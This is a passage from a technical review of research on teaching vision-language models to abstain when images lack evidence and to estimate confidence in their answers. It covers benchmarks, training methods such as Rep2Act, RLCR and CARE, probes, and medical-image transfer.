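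He and Chen built a dataset, VAD-R (Visual Answerability Diagnosis with Rationales), from unedited photographs. One question asks for the number on a distant, out-of-focus billboard, and another asks how many objects are reflected on a car. Both questions are relevant to their photographs, but the photographs don't show enough detail to answer them.

A large VLM wrote the questions, along with a reason why each one could or could not be answered. After initial filtering, He and Chen had 30,386 questions. They discarded those whose answerability a text probe could predict most easily, which left 8,357. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, then checked the 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions and accepted 926. He and Chen combined these with an equal number of answerable questions to make a final set of 1,852, and set aside 300 for testing. A human expert examined 100 of the test questions and confirmed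 93.

Probes perform at chance on VAD-R, with 48.2% accuracy from text and 47.6% from images. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes learned from only 300 questions here and from thousands on the other benchmarks. The kinds of missing evidence are also fairly narrow. About 52% of the unanswerable questions concern something too small or too low in resolution, and 44% something hidden from view. Fewer than 10% ask about something that isn't in the picture at all. (Some questions have more than one label.)

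### The gap between judging and answering

On the VAD-R test, eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when answering directly, but identified 78.0% when asked to judge whether the questions could be answered. The gap was wider for three commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which declined 16.3% but identified 94.9%.

Greater caution explains part of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 98.7% of the unanswerable questions when asked to judge, but it accepted only 38.4% of the answerable ones. Caution can't explain all of it, though, because the open models' accuracy in separating the two groups rose from 55.7% to 77.6%. Qwen3.6-27B was the best judge, at 91.3%, but its score is probably too high because the same model had decided which questions counted as unanswerable.

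He and Chen then tested whether models' hidden states also reflect this judgement when the models are simply answering. They calculated the average hidden state for answerable questions and for unanswerable ones, took the difference as a direction, and used a new question's position along it as an answerability score. They derived a direction from the prompt that asked for a judgement and applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-3B while it was answering directly. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 90.0%, almost as high as the 92.0% when the model was judging. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 94.0% and 94.5%.

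So the model has information about answerability even when it invents an answer. He and Chen suggest that this information has little effect on what the model writes because ordinary training so heavily rewards replies with content. However, a direction found on one dataset may represent something narrower than answerability. In VAD-R, it could just mark objects that are small, distant or hidden, because most of the unanswerable questions involve such objects.

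### How Rep2Act works

Rep2Act, the training method that He and Chen propose, trains the model to begin each reply with a routing token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable. The model then writes a short rationale, followed by either an answer or an explanation of what the image lacks.

The first step trains a routing head, a small classifier on the model's hidden states, while the model itself stays frozen. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the head averages the states from eleven of the later layers at the last token of the prompt and predicts A or U. The next step trains the routing head and a set of low-rank adapters together on the full objective, which adds the routing head's classification loss, a margin loss and a route-contrastive loss to the ordinary text loss.

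The margin loss works on the model's own scores for the two routing tokens, $v_A$ and $v_U$. With $s=+1$ for an answerable question and $s=-1$ for an unanswerable one, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-s\,(v_A-v_U)\bigr)$$

The loss is zero only when the right token leads the wrong one by at least 1, which gives the right token a probability of at least 73% when only the two are compared.

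A correct routing token doesn't guarantee a reply that matches it. The model may write U and then answer anyway, which He and Chen call route drift. To discourage this, they run the reference reply through the model twice, once after the correct token $y$ and once after the opposite token $\bar y$. Let $N_r(b)$ and $N_a(b)$ be the average negative log-likelihood per token of the reference rationale and answer after token $b$. The route-contrastive loss is

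$$g=\tfrac12\bigl[N_r(\bar y)-N_r(y)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[N_a(\bar y)-N_a(y)\bigr],\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{RC}}=\max(0,\;0.1-g)$$

If the text is just as likely after either token, $g$ is zero and the model receives the full penalty of 0.1. It can avoid the penalty only by making the reply depend on the verdict.

At test time, the method averages the routing head's probability with the probability from the token scores, weighting them equally for the smaller model. It picks A if the result is at least 50%, then inserts the chosen token and lets the model continue.

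The margin loss and the route-contrastive loss both improve the model's choice between answering and declining. With neither, the 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly on 73.0% of the VAD-R test questions. Either one alone raised this to about 78%, and the two together raised it to 86.3%. The margin loss alone made the replies less consistent with the routing token (89.0%, down from 95.7%), and adding the contrastive loss corrected this. A simpler method, which only pushed the hidden states during answering towards their values during judging, added less than one percentage point.

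Besides VAD-R, the training data included 1,703 answerable questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science problems, and 1,703 unanswerable ones from VizWiz. In these added examples, the type of picture reveals whether the question is answerable, the kind of shortcut He and Chen criticise elsewhere. They limited its effect by excluding these examples' routing tokens from the loss.

### From VAD-R to other benchmarks

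He and Chen tested the 3-billion-parameter model on TUBench and UNK-VQA without further training. The next table compares its results with those of two other methods on the same base model. One is a logistic regression on the frozen model's scores for the first token of its reply. The other, semantic entropy, samples ten replies and measures how much they differ in meaning.

| Test set | Always the commonest verdict | Rep2Act accuracy | Rep2Act AUROC | Logistic regression AUROC | Semantic entropy AUROC |
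|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD-R | 50.0% | 87.33% | 92.98% | 90.71% | 69.44% |
| TUBench | 51.1% | 54.21% | 57.19% | 57.07% | 53.54% |
| UNK-VQA | 53.8% | 55.37% | 57.71% | 55.55% | 51.34% |

Rep2Act loses most of its ability to recognize unanswerable questions on TUBench and UNK-VQA. Always replying "answerable" on TUBench would give 51.1% accuracy, and always replying "unanswerable" on UNK-VQA would give 53.8%. Rep2Act beats these baselines by about three points on one and less than two on the other. Adjusting the threshold wouldn't help much, because an AUROC of 57% means that the scores are only slightly better than chance at ranking answerable questions above unanswerable ones.

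The logistic regression fell just as far, although it left the model's weights unchanged, so the problem isn't limited to Rep2Act's training. Both methods seem to read signals from the model that are largely specific to VAD-R.

TUBench includes code and geometry, so a change of subject might explain the fall there. That explanation is less convincing for UNK-VQA, which uses everyday photographs, as VAD-R does, and differs mainly in how its questions became unanswerable. When Ahmed and colleagues changed the subject but still used blank and swapped images to make questions unanswerable, their models' performance barely fell. The two experiments used different models and measures, but together they suggest that a new reason for declining is harder for models than a new subject.

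Difficulty is another possible cause. Semantic entropy also fell to near chance, even though it needs no training on answerability, so the questions themselves may be harder for the model. Separating the two causes would require a model trained directly on TUBench or UNK-VQA with images and questions together, and He and Chen don't report one.

They nevertheless conclude that Rep2Act "generalizes effectively", based mainly on its results under TUBench's official protocol. This protocol uses a different prompt for each part of the benchmark and reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the unanswerable questions. Rep2Act averaged 53.3%, above the older commercial models GPT-4 Turbo (37.1%) and GPT-4o (52.2%) but slightly below GPT-4o mini (53.5%).

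F1 is a poor basis for this claim because it rewards a readiness to decline. A system that called every question unanswerable would average about 65%. Accuracy is more informative:

| Part of TUBench | F1, always "unanswerable" | F1, base model | F1, Rep2Act | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, Rep2Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 61.7% | 7.0% | 42.1% | 55.4% | 59.4% |
| General visual questions | 66.7% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 68.2% |
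| Geometry | 66.7% | 23.2% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 60.2% |
| Tables | 66.7% | 19.0% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| Average | 65.4% | 29.6% | 53.3% | 59.2% | 64.9% |

By this measure, some transfer did occur. Average accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to roughly the level of much larger commercial models. Most of the gain came from tables, where an empty cell is easy to see. On general visual questions, probably the part closest to VAD-R, accuracy fell by about three points. The same model also scored far higher on the same questions under the official protocol than the 54.21% it scored in the other test, so the result depends heavily on the prompt and on how the researchers interpreted the replies.

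Results under UNK-VQA's official protocol offer less support. When asked for a verdict, the model improved from 52.4% to 54.8%. In the multiple-choice version, it improved from 18.7% to 28.2%, while guessing among the four options gives 25%.

He and Chen also report that scores on two standard sets hardly changed after training. The smaller model went from 60.1% to 59.7% on GQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, and from 79.6% to 79.3% on TextVQA. Training therefore preserved the model's ability to answer, and widespread false abstention on such images is unlikely. These scores don't show that abstention transferred, because a model that never abstained could score just as well.

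### Steering the internal signal

If a model already holds information about answerability, a developer might use that information without retraining the model. *Dr. No* tries this on LLaVA-1.6, an open model with seven billion parameters. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to find features that are more active when the model correctly declines to answer and others that are more active when it correctly answers. While the model reads a new question, the method strengthens three of the features linked to declining and weakens three linked to answering, mainly on inputs where the declining features are already active.

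The researchers found these features using questions from GQA, which they made unanswerable by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option. On UNK-VQA, steering raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer from 33.2% to 50.3%, but lowered the share of answerable questions it got right from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of these two shares rose from 35.2% to 38.7%, slightly above the 37.3% from the best confidence threshold.

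On MM-UPD, the benefit depended on why the question was unanswerable. Each score below is the share of question pairs in which the model answered the intact version correctly and declined to answer the broken one.

| Why the question is unanswerable | Unsteered | Steered | Best confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right option missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
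| Image doesn't fit the question | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |

Steering beat the confidence thresholds only for mismatched images. *Dr. No* explains the weak result for missing options by noting that the image and question still fit together, so the model can detect the problem only by checking the answer options. Yet the GQA questions included cases with the right option removed, so the features should have covered this problem. One possible reason they didn't is that the researchers kept only the unanswerable examples that LLaVA had already declined, and it may have declined few with missing options.

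These aren't pure transfer results either, because the researchers used labelled validation questions to choose the steering layer, steering strength and confidence thresholds separately for each benchmark.

*TRAPSBench* reports more favourable results for the internal signal. It contains 1,404 pairs built from simulated physics scenes. In half of the pairs, one video shows the outcome and the other hides it, because a wall blocks the view or the video stops before a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, has settled. The other half keep the full video and change the question. Probes trained on Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states for one group of scenes could tell answerable from unanswerable cases in another group, with an AUROC of up to 91%.

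That figure is a best case, since the researchers used labels from the target scenes to pick the best layer. All the videos also come from one simulator. Even so, steering with directions learned from chaotic scenes affected abstention only in their own domains, although a direction learned from blocked views affected it in other domains. The two kinds were nearly at right angles, so the model apparently doesn't represent every missing outcome in the same way.

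### How far the prompt alone can move abstention

A change in abstention may come from the wording of the prompt rather than from training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tested three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with two prompts. Both allowed the model to decline, but one also stated consequences for wrong answers. On the exam questions, the prompt that stated consequences raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 1.2% to 41.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 4.9% to 37.2% for GPT-5. On the document questions, it raised abstention from 17.0% to 71.2% for Claude and from 2.0% to 53.5% for GPT-5.

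Claude's accuracy on answerable exam questions fell by only one point, to 59.7%, and the published totals imply that it declined to answer about 5% of them. The prompt therefore did more than make the model more cautious about all questions.

The improvement was uneven, however. With the stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of the exam questions that researchers had rewritten to ask for something impossible, but only 26.2% of those with part of the image masked or cropped. For documents, it declined 86.4% of questions when the evidence was missing and 37.6% when the document contradicted itself. The prompt would therefore protect users best when the fault is most obvious.

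Newer models still need a prompt that tells them to abstain. On *TRAPSBench* videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30% of the unanswerable cases when the prompt didn't mention abstention. When told to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 83%, and false abstention rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. The same approach can fail badly on a weaker model. In *Dr. No*, LLaVA-1.6 declined 93.8% of UNK-VQA's unanswerable questions when told to abstain, but it answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly.

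*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that declines more often has recognised that evidence is missing. The study tested three open models, with two to eight billion parameters, on 900 questions from MoHoBench, a set of unanswerable questions about images. The questions are unanswerable because they need outside context, rest on a false premise, call for a subjective or philosophical judgement, or describe their object too vaguely. A language model classified each reply as an attempted answer or a refusal, and grouped the refusals by the reason given.

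Telling models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. A vague instruction, "If the following request should not be answered, refuse and briefly explain why", raised them by 18 to 41 points and had the larger effect on InternVL3-2B. The models evidently respond to permission to refuse as well as to the stated reason.

The position of the instruction also mattered. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the two InternVL models and raised them by 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These averages understate the instability, since across the instructions, changing the position switched the response between an answer and a refusal on 14% to 24% of questions.

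Training had the strongest effect. Suresh and colleagues used 10,000 training examples to compare ordinary fine-tuning with three methods that learn from preferred and rejected replies. Before training, and without any added instruction, the three models refused 14% to 35% of the test questions. After ordinary fine-tuning they refused 88% to 95%, and one of the preference methods, ORPO, had a similar effect. In up to a third of the replies, however, the model both refused and tried to answer. A benchmark that checks only for words of refusal could count such replies as successes.

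Near-total refusal on MoHoBench is also weak evidence that a model will decline questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, because the test questions belonged to the same four categories as the training questions. Refusal may not transfer, since in Ahmed and colleagues' generic-refusal experiment, a model trained on questions that no picture could answer learned mostly to recognise their wording.

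Suresh and colleagues also tried steering. They computed a direction by subtracting a model's average hidden state on questions it had answered from its average on questions it had refused, then added that direction during later replies. Refusals rose by 1 to 15 points in each model under all seven combinations of instruction and position. The effect transferred between prompts within a single benchmark. Every question used to compute the direction was unanswerable, so the direction separates refusing from answering and may have little to do with whether the image contains the evidence.

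The researchers checked for false abstention by asking the trained and steered models to describe images, and none of the models refused. Those requests are very easy to answer. A harder test would use specific questions that resemble the unanswerable ones but can be answered from the picture, as VAD-R and *TRAPSBench* do.

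## Learned confidence on unfamiliar everyday images

A model can also give a wrong answer when the image contains the right one, for example by misreading a sign or miscounting the slices of a pizza. To abstain in such cases, a system must estimate its chance of error, and developers have to train that estimate on answers already marked right or wrong. Several experiments test whether an estimate trained on one set of questions still works for detecting errors on another.

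### Selectors and memorised answers

Whitehead and colleagues raised CLIP-ViL's coverage with a small network called a selector. It uses the internal representations of a trained question-answering model, whose weights stay fixed. The selector is trained to predict, as a single number, how much credit the model's answer earned from the human annotators.

A selector has to be trained on examples of the model's mistakes, but a model makes few mistakes on questions it has memorised. One version of CLIP-ViL answered 87% of its training questions correctly but only 71% of new ones. A selector trained on the model's own training questions therefore overestimates how often the model is right. Whitehead and colleagues avoided this by training the selector on 86,000 questions that the model had never seen. Dividing the questions this way left both the model and the selector with less training data.

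Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, found a way to use all the training data for both the main model and the selector. They divided the training set into ten parts with no images in common and trained ten "peer" models, each on nine of the parts. Each peer then answered the questions in the part it had not seen, and the researchers graded its answers. They trained the main model on the full training set, then trained a selector on top of it, using the peers' grades as targets. After training, only the main model and its selector are used. The method assumes that models trained in the same way will do poorly on the same questions.

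On new questions from VQA v2, CLIP-ViL could answer 5.5% of questions at 1% risk using its own probabilities. Training a selector on the model's own graded answers to its training questions raised coverage to only 6.5%, but using peer grades raised it to 18.4%. The benefit was smaller for OFA-Large, a stronger model, which went from 31.5% with its own grades to 32.9% with peer grades. Peer training may also take less compute than it seems to, since two peers worked almost as well as ten for OFA-Base.

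### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

To test transfer, Dancette and colleagues added questions from AdVQA, which people wrote to defeat models trained on VQA v2. Both datasets use the same task and photographs from the same collection, so only the questions are unfamiliar. The next table shows OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk before and after AdVQA questions replaced a tenth of the test.

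| Source of confidence | VQA v2 only | 10% AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 16.3% | 1.3% |
| Selector trained on the model's own grades | 31.5% | 22.7% |
| Selector trained on peer grades | 32.9% | 25.4% |

Accuracy fell by only three points, from 77.8% to 74.8%, which implies that the model answered about 48% of the AdVQA questions correctly. The model's own probabilities became almost useless at this risk level, because some of its mistakes on the new questions were among its most confident answers. The selectors lost much less coverage, but still more than necessary. A selector that identified and declined every AdVQA question would have kept nine tenths of its original coverage, or 29.6%, compared with 25.4% for the better selector.

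The loss is far worse when half the questions are unfamiliar. With a selector trained on withheld data, OFA-Base could answer 23.8% of VQA v2 questions at 1% risk, but only 2.7% of an even mixture of VQA v2 and AdVQA questions. If the system had declined every AdVQA question, it could still have answered about 12% of the mixture. Instead, its confident errors on AdVQA questions counted toward the 1% risk limit, so it had to decline familiar questions that it could have answered safely.

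Those figures are also optimistic, because they use the best threshold for the test data, which a developer can't know in advance. To measure the effect, Dancette and colleagues set thresholds on familiar questions and scored the systems by effective reliability, with a penalty of 100 for each wrong answer. A system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions with one error scores (199 − 100)/1,000, or 9.9%. With two errors it scores −0.2%, which is worse than the zero it would get by declining every question. Once a third of the questions came from AdVQA, every method scored below zero.

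Two obvious remedies did little to improve coverage at 1% risk on the mixture with 10% AdVQA. Giving the selector extra scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs barely changed coverage (19.1% without them, 19.9% and 19.0% with two different scores). Training the selector on other unfamiliar questions, from VizWiz and a set that requires outside knowledge, lowered coverage slightly. Kamath and colleagues had found that such training helped a text model, so its benefits for text don't necessarily carry over to images.

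### Uncertainty in the model's weights

A selector leaves the underlying model as overconfident as before. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2026) instead changed how they trained the model. They used variational training, which learns a bell curve for each weight, with a mean and a variance, rather than a single value. An optimiser called IVON makes this possible with about as much compute as ordinary training.

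To answer a question, the method draws 64 sets of weights from these curves, runs the question through the model with each set and averages the probabilities. Its confidence is the winning answer's average probability minus the standard deviation of that probability across the draws. The subtraction penalises an answer that depends heavily on which plausible weights the model uses. If the winning answers to two questions both average 80%, with standard deviations of 5 and 25 points, their confidence scores are 75% and 55%.

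On VQA v2, BEiT-3 large could answer 37.1% of the questions at 1% risk with the full method, compared with 32.2% after ordinary training, while its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. The gain was larger for ViLT, an older and weaker model, which went from 10.6% to 19.7%. Using the mean weights alone avoids the 64 passes per question and let BEiT-3 large answer 35.4%. An ensemble of three ordinarily trained copies did about as well as the full method, at 37.0%, but required three training runs.

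Wieczorek and colleagues then tested BEiT-3 large on the same kind of mixtures, with up to two thirds of the questions from AdVQA. As that share rose, coverage at 1% risk fell by about the same number of percentage points under both kinds of training, so the variational model still led by about five points when half the questions were unfamiliar. It also stayed better calibrated, although accuracy fell equally fast for both models. These results show that the variational model's advantage persists on unfamiliar questions, but not that it loses less coverage on them. The researchers' suggestion that variational training may be fundamentally more robust is therefore generous, since it relies on a constant lead being a growing proportion of a shrinking coverage.

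### Rewarding a stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a text-generating model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. What the model learns about its own uncertainty therefore depends on the reward.

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This gives a model no reason to abstain, because even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Suppose abstaining instead earns a fixed reward $a$ between 0 and 1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so the model should answer whenever $p>a$. If $a$ is 0.5, it should answer whether $p$ is 51% or 99%, and the reward doesn't encourage it to distinguish the two. A user who later wants fewer errors can't get them by raising a threshold, because the model has learned only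 whether each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach make a similar objection to methods that learn to abstain directly.

RLCR, a method from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewards the stated confidence itself. Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R=y-(c-y)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% confidence gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating 100% and 0 for stating 0%. In general, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. That reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

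Not every honest scoring rule has this second property. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most −0.19 on average. The model could score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong with zero confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model, on either Wikipedia questions or mathematics, then tested it on the training subject and several others. They compared its stated confidence with the output of a separate classifier, a model of the same size trained to predict whether an ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

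| Training subject and source of confidence | AUROC, same subject | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, same subject | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions, stated confidence | 69% | 68% | 3% | 21% |
| Wikipedia questions, classifier | 66% | 58% | 7% | 24% |
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 67% | 60% | 10% | 25% |
| Mathematics, classifier | 78% | 55% | 10% | 33% |

After training on Wikipedia questions, the stated confidence ranked answers as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but its calibration error was seven times as large, so a developer would have to reset the threshold. After training on mathematics, its ranking also weakened on new subjects. The classifier's ranking weakened more in both cases, even though it performed better on mathematics itself. Damani and colleagues suggest that stated confidence may transfer better because the same model solves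 the problem and assesses the solution, so the assessment can draw on what the model used to find the answer.

### Rewarding confidence relative to other questions

A model can be well calibrated on average and still answer almost no questions at low risk. After RLCR training on mathematics, the model wrote only round confidence values such as 0.8 or 0.9. If more than 5% of the answers at the highest value are wrong, no threshold can keep the risk to 5%. RLCR produced the model described earlier that could answer only 0.8% of the mathematics problems at 5% risk, while CARE, the method that Rodriguez and Rohrbach propose, produced the equally accurate model that could answer 42.4%.

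CARE pools the model's recent answers to many questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several risk tolerances, it finds the threshold $\tau$ that accepts the most answers while keeping the error rate within the tolerance. It then rewards right answers for being above the threshold and wrong answers for being below it:

$$R=(2y-1)\,\mathrm{sign}(c-\tau)\,|c-\tau|^2$$

(The exponent is adjustable.) Suppose a pool contains five answers. If the user tolerates no errors, the system can accept only the top two, so the threshold is 0.8. If the user tolerates a 25% error rate, the system can accept the top four, one of which is wrong, and the threshold drops to 0.6.

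| Answer | Confidence | Reward with no errors allowed | Reward with 25% errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0 | +0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Right | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.4 | +0.16 | +0.04 |

The wrong answer at 0.7 is 0.1 below the strict threshold, so its reward is $0.1^2$, or +0.01. It is 0.1 above the looser threshold, so its reward there is −0.01. The right answer at 0.6 loses 0.04 under the strict tolerance because its confidence is too low compared with the others. The reward thus depends on the confidence of the other answers in the pool, and training at several tolerances rewards distinctions along the whole confidence scale.

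The full method also keeps the Brier term and adds rewards for using varied numbers. Removing the threshold rewards cut coverage at 5% risk from 42.4% to 16.3%, while removing the Brier term lowered it by only about two points. Computing the thresholds from 32 answers to a single question gave no coverage, although so few answers also make the thresholds noisy.

At 5% risk, the CARE model could answer 42.4% of the mathematics problems but only 15.9% of the questions on other subjects, where RLCR could answer 4.9%. Lower accuracy explains part of CARE's drop. The model was right on 73.1% of the mathematics problems and 53.6% of the other questions, so even a perfect ranking of its answers by confidence would have allowed coverage of at most about 77% and 56%. CARE reached a little over half of that maximum on mathematics and a little over a quarter on other subjects, so the ranking of its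 most confident answers also got worse. The separate classifier's coverage fell further, from 33.6% to 1.5%.

The results on a second model, a small version of Gemma 4, were mixed. After training on mathematics, it could answer only 0.7% of the mathematics problems at 5% risk with CARE and none with RLCR. When the researchers trained it on Wikipedia questions instead, CARE raised coverage on those questions from zero to 58.2%, but coverage on other subjects was lower with CARE (5.0%) than with RLCR (7.8%).

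None of the RLCR or CARE experiments involved images. They suggest that the choice of reward affects how well confidence carries over to new material, and that a model may keep much of its ability to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, even when its stated probabilities are wrong. Both points could well hold for VLMs. But a VLM can misread an image and then reason correctly from the misreading, whereas a language model receives the exact text of the question. Training a model to judge its own reasoning may not help with such errors, and text experiments can't measure them. Researchers have since trained VLMs to state confidence on medical questions, where the images themselves change.

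### Detecting errors in reading text

Reading text in images is a good test of visual error because the answer is usually visible and a single wrong character can matter. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect such errors in two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma3-12B. Their most accurate probe averages the model's hidden states over the words of its answer. A small network for each layer predicts whether the answer is right, and the probe combines the predictions from the five best layers by vote.

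The researchers used four datasets. OCRBench v2 covers many kinds of text and documents, SEED-Bench-2-Plus has charts, maps and web pages, HierText has signs and documents, and EgoTextVQA has videos filmed from a driver's or a household robot's viewpoint. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the other three, so the test data differ from the training data in source and partly in task, though every task involves reading.

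The table shows how often the system made the right decision for Qwen, either giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one. The comparison method, self-consistency, samples five answers and measures how closely they agree, with only a threshold to tune. The last column shows how often always answering or always declining would be the right decision, whichever does better on each test set. Its figures are calculated from the error rates implied by the published scores.

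| Probe trained on | Probe, same dataset | Probe, other three | Self-consistency, other three | Better fixed policy, other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | 78.9% | 66.8% | 63.1% | 59.0% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 76.3% | 53.7% | 68.0% | 58.3% |
| HierText | 70.9% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 59.0% |
| EgoTextVQA | 73.8% | 62.3% | 64.2% | 56.5% |

The probes beat the better fixed policy by 10 to 23 points on the datasets they were trained on. On the other datasets, three of the four probes beat it by only 4 to 8 points, and the one trained on charts, maps and web pages did worse than the fixed policy. Self-consistency was less accurate than the probes on their training datasets but transferred better in three of the four cases. On Gemma, it beat the hidden-state probe in all four. A probe that reads attention to the image instead of hidden states transferred somewhat better on average, but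 on Qwen it also fell short of self-consistency in three of the four cases.

These results are weaker evidence that the probes generalise across datasets than the paper's abstract suggests. Training on OCRBench v2 worked best, which Yao and colleagues attribute to its variety. But the dataset is also more than four times the size of SEED-Bench-2-Plus, so the extra examples may explain some of the advantage.

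A second test gave much better results. The researchers altered HierText by masking the text, adding noise, asking about text that wasn't there or making the model begin its answer with a phrase of doubt. Probes trained on the original dataset made the right decision 82.5% of the time on average. This test changed the cause of the errors but used images from the same source. The alterations should also make more of the answers wrong, and the average doesn't separate false abstention from correct abstention, so a probe that abstained too often could still score well.

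### Separating what a model sees from what it concludes

A model can give a wrong answer because it misreads the image or because it draws too firm a conclusion from a correct reading. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a model to avoid both errors, with a separate reward for avoiding each. Their images show ambiguous scenes, such as a pile of unmarked capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. The images lack the evidence needed to settle the question, so these cases are closer to the first ground for abstaining than to likely error. The method is still relevant here because it locates the error within the model's reasoning.

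The model first describes the image, then judges whether the description supports a conclusion, and then replies. Reddy and colleagues call the middle step "calibration", although the model gives its judgement in words, not as a probability. They built 3,000 examples of such reasoning, half of which were sound. In the other half, either the description was wrong, or it was accurate but the judgement was too confident. They trained a small VLM on these examples to mark each step right or wrong, and used its marks as the reward for training Qwen 3.5 2B. They also trained a second scoring model on the same examples to mark only the outcome.

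The test used 931 image-request pairs from MMSafetyBench. The images came from a different source than the training images, but the task was much the same. Three frontier models had unanimously judged each pair ambiguous. A reply counted as correct only if the model declined because the scene was unclear. The untrained model did so on 48.7% of the pairs, the model trained on outcomes alone on 48.3%, and the model trained with step-by-step marks on 61.6%. Both kinds of training raised accuracy on clear images from 47% to between 54% and 55%. On Gemma 4 E4B, step-by-step marks raised correct abstention from 59.0% to 63.6%.

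False abstention stayed fairly low. Under a second set of scoring instructions, Qwen trained with step-by-step marks declined to answer on 4.8% of clear, safe images, compared with 11.7% with outcome marks and 0.3% before training. Under the same instructions, its abstention on ambiguous images rose from 21.8% to 91.1%, a gain of 69 percentage points, compared with 13 under the first set. The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the automated judge's instructions. Reddy and colleagues ran each training once, and no person checked the labels or the judge's decisions.

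A shortcut could also explain some of the gain. Image generators produced all the ambiguous pictures in both training and testing, while the clear training images came from existing collections that include ordinary photographs. Reddy and colleagues used three generators so that the model couldn't rely on the style of any one of them, but it could still learn that generated pictures in general tend to be ambiguous. Testing the model on ambiguous photographs and clear generated images would show how much it relies on this shortcut.

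## Confidence thresholds on medical images from new sources

A developer who wants a VLM to decline radiograph questions when it is uncertain may have few radiograph answers marked right or wrong, but many marked answers about everyday photographs. *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tested whether a confidence score learned from photographs works on medical images. It also measured how many questions a hospital could leave to the model without exceeding a chosen error rate.

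### From photographs to scans

The researchers trained separate small probes for each of five open models, which have 4.5 to 27 billion active parameters. They used 20,000 questions from GQA, the set of everyday scenes, for training and 5,000 more to choose settings. They then applied the probes unchanged to three medical sets. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, and the five models together answered 60.9% of them correctly. Their accuracy was 47.2% on GMAI-MMBench, a multiple-choice test that covers many specialties, and 39.5% on the pathology questions of PathVQA.

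All three sets were out of distribution for the probes, which had not been trained on any medical images. The VLMs may well have been trained on such images, since their data could include public medical collections. The experiment therefore tests whether the confidence score transfers to medicine, but not necessarily whether the VLM does.

GPT-5 mini marked each answer right or wrong. Its marks matched a human annotator's on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers.

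The study compared nine ways of estimating confidence. Two use only the probabilities the model computed while generating its answer. Token likelihood averages the probabilities of the chosen words, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives. Three others query the model again. P(True) uses the probability that the model says "yes" when asked whether the proposed answer is correct, Self-Probing prompts the model for a rating from 0 to 100, and Prompt Ensemble averages the confidence over the original question and ten paraphrases.

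The remaining four are trained probes. SAPLMA uses a single hidden state, InternalInspector combines several kinds of internal state, and CCPS measures how the internal states react to small disturbances. BICR, from *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), is trained on each image alongside a blank one and is meant to give lower confidence when the model isn't using the image. Only these four were trained on photographs, so the other five indicate what a developer could achieve without training.

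### Ranking and calibration on medical questions

The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting errors and its calibration error. It omits calibration error for the two token scores because they aren't meant as probabilities.

| Estimator | AUROC, SLAKE | AUROC, GMAI-MMBench | AUROC, PathVQA | ECE, SLAKE | ECE, GMAI-MMBench | ECE, PathVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | 65.3% | 62.8% | 64.9% | – | – | – |
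| Token entropy | 65.3% | 62.7% | 65.1% | – | – | – |
| P(True) | 64.3% | 61.9% | 56.3% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 39.0% |
| Self-Probing | 63.5% | 55.8% | 57.4% | 30.2% | 38.9% | 47.3% |
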